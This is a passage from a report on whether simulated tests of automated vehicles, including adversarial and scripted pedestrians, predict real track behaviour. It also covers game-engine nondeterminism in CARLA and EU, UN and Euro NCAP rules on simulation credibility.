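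To reduce the effect of the dummy's timing, they simulated four track runs five more times each, using the actual timings from the track. They then compared the car's paths using a measure that averages differences over the whole run, on which a constant shift of 1 metre counts as 1. The real path differed from the simulated ones by 0.9 to 1.4, while the simulated ones differed from each other by 0.2 to 0.4. Random variation between simulations therefore explains only a small part of the gap. The simulated car also turned more sharply than the real one, possibly because the simulator didn't properly model the effect of a slight uphill slope.

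Recordings from the track suggested why the car had failed in the six unsafe runs. In four, Apollo kept switching between yielding to the pedestrian and going first. In another, it wrongly predicted that the pedestrian would walk around the car. In the run that ended in a collision, it failed to detect the dummy for at least a second.

Two of these faults, the failed detection and the switching, occurred in different runs of the same case. A simulated failure and a real one can therefore have the same outcome but different causes, so a developer who fixes the fault found in the simulator may leave the one in the real vehicle in place.

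The dummy followed the same simple script as the simulated pedestrian, so the experiment doesn't show whether people hesitate in this way. A collision with a suicidal pedestrian could carry over to the track and still never happen in traffic. Tuning a real car to avoid it could cause needless braking, as it did in the simulated car that Wang and colleagues tuned on the jaywalker.

### A hidden pedestrian on a closed road

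*Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* describes a more recent experiment, from August 2025, with a different vehicle and a more familiar danger. A language model invented dangerous situations from traffic rules, driving-test questions and types of real crash. The researchers then recreated two of these on a closed road and ran each 15 times, limiting the vehicle's speed for safety.

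In one scenario, a pedestrian suddenly emerged from behind an obstruction, and the vehicle reacted too late in 11 of 15 runs. In the other, the vehicle turned left across the path of an accelerating scooter and failed to change course in 9 of 15 runs.

These results show that at least one real automated vehicle had trouble with a hidden pedestrian in this layout. A single sensor glitch is unlikely to explain the results of fifteen repetitions, but the true rate could still be anywhere from about 45% to 92%. More repetitions would narrow that range, but they wouldn't show how other vehicles would perform or how this one would respond to a pedestrian who appeared slightly further away.

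A late reaction is also hard to interpret without the car's speed and its distance from the pedestrian. At 20 km/h, a car that responds in half a second and brakes at 7 metres per second squared needs about 5 metres to stop. If the pedestrian emerges 4 metres ahead, the car will hit them even with excellent software, unless it can steer clear. The description of the experiment gives neither figure, so it doesn't show that a better driving program would have avoided the pedestrian.

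The team overstates what the results show about the simulator when it calls them definitive evidence that its scenarios identify physical risks. The simulated tests used different driving programs from the real vehicle's, mostly ones trained by reinforcement learning, and the researchers recreated the scenarios by arranging a similar layout. Unlike Fremont and colleagues, they didn't compare the same software in matching simulated and real runs, and the scenarios they tested only in simulation may carry over less well. The experiment confirms that one suggested danger is worth testing, but it can't show how often the simulator's predictions are right.

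### When the same test gives different results

A simulated failure may not reappear even when an engineer repeats the same test in simulation. CARLA uses a game engine, software written to draw and animate video games. Games need to run smoothly, but they do not need to reproduce a crash exactly each time.

Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, measured this variation in CARLA. They sent cars and pedestrians along fixed routes at a T-junction and repeated each of six tests 1,000 times, sometimes while other programs kept the computer busy. They calculated the standard deviation of each road user's position at every moment and considered up to 1 centimetre acceptable. The table gives the largest value in each test.

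| Test | All results | Before any collision, with computer load up to 75% |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | Practically zero |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | Practically zero | Practically zero |

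Collisions caused the largest deviations. After a car hit the pedestrian, the car's path varied widely between runs, and about five seconds later so did the path of the other car, which wasn't involved in the collision. The load on the computer also affected the variation, probably by changing the order in which tasks ran. Giving the simulator priority over other programs reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

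Such deviations can be rare enough to miss. In a first trial, 997 of 1,000 runs agreed almost perfectly, and the other three were off by more than 10 centimetres. An engineer who repeated that test 100 times would have a 74% chance of seeing no such run. Chance and colleagues therefore recommend looking at the worst deviation rather than the average, and ending each test at the first collision. The exact figures apply to one computer and an old version of CARLA.

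For comparisons of pedestrian agents, the problem is worst when runs continue after a collision. Such runs are less repeatable with an adversarial pedestrian than with a human-like one, because the adversarial one causes more collisions. An agent that needs a lot of computing power, such as one that plans ahead, might also increase the variation by loading the computer. Neither problem is likely to affect the Bristol comparisons much, because those tests ran in simple two-dimensional worlds and ended as soon as a pedestrian entered the precondition zone.

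Before a collision, the variation in position is usually too small to matter. At 30 km/h, 7 centimetres shifts the post-encroachment time (PET) by less than 0.01 seconds, so it could change the result only for encounters almost exactly at the 1.5-second limit.

However, driving software can make the differences much larger, and the cars in this study had none. If the software detects a pedestrian one frame later, it may drive on instead of braking. The repeated simulations by Fremont and colleagues varied even though the LGSVL simulator is deterministic, so the variation must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator. With such variation, using the same random seed for two pedestrian agents doesn't guarantee a fair comparison. If one test in 20 changes its result when repeated, a difference of two hits per 100 tests may not be caused by the pedestrians. Running each starting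 situation several times would show how large this effect is.

### What regulators require

EU Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, requires a manufacturer that uses models with random elements to state how much their results vary and to be able to rerun the models deterministically. A pedestrian agent with a fixed seed meets the second requirement only if the rest of the simulator is repeatable too.

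The rules list five properties of a credible simulation: what it can do, how accurately it reproduces the target data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, what training its users need, and whether it suits the purpose. The manufacturer must explain its modelling assumptions, document the data it used to check the models, and justify why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test.

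These principles apply to any simulation model, whether of a pedestrian or a camera. But none of the requirements above specifies how closely a simulated pedestrian must match real people, for example by setting an acceptable error in its gap-acceptance curve. The regulation's track tests include pedestrian targets with simple movements, such as an initially hidden pedestrian who crosses the car's path at 5 km/h in a parking facility.

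*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended these rules in March 2026 but left their principles on simulation unchanged. It added tests for automated valet parking, in which hidden and visible road users cross in front of the car with a high risk of collision. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision.

The United Nations forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first global rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports. The rules consist of two parallel texts, UN Regulation No. 185 and a global technical regulation, for countries with different approval systems. Manufacturers must test in simulation, on a track and on real roads, according to a summary of the technical regulation in *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a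 website that tracks vehicle rules. They present the results in a safety case.

According to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the draft UN regulation has a table of pedestrian, cyclist and animal behaviours, but the rules rely more on the safety case and on monitoring after release than on strict pass/fail tests. A list of behaviours helps a manufacturer decide what to simulate, but it isn't evidence that the simulated pedestrians hesitate, hurry or turn back as often as real ones. Showing that would require the kinds of comparison with human data described earlier.

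Euro NCAP, which isn't a regulator, has a more concrete check. Under its virtual testing procedure of March 2025, a manufacturer first compares its simulation with its own physical tests and then predicts the car's results across a grid of test conditions. Euro NCAP (2025) picks some of these conditions at random and tests them physically, so the manufacturer can't choose only conditions that its simulator reproduces well. With scripted dummies, though, this checks the sensors, the vehicle's motion and the timing, but not whether a person would have moved like the dummy.

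Regulators are still working on the UN provisions. Documents from an October 2026 meeting, which GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises, include a European Commission list of points on testing and credibility that need further work. Japan separately raised the concern that the behaviour of end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model handles everything from perception to driving decisions, can be hard to reproduce.
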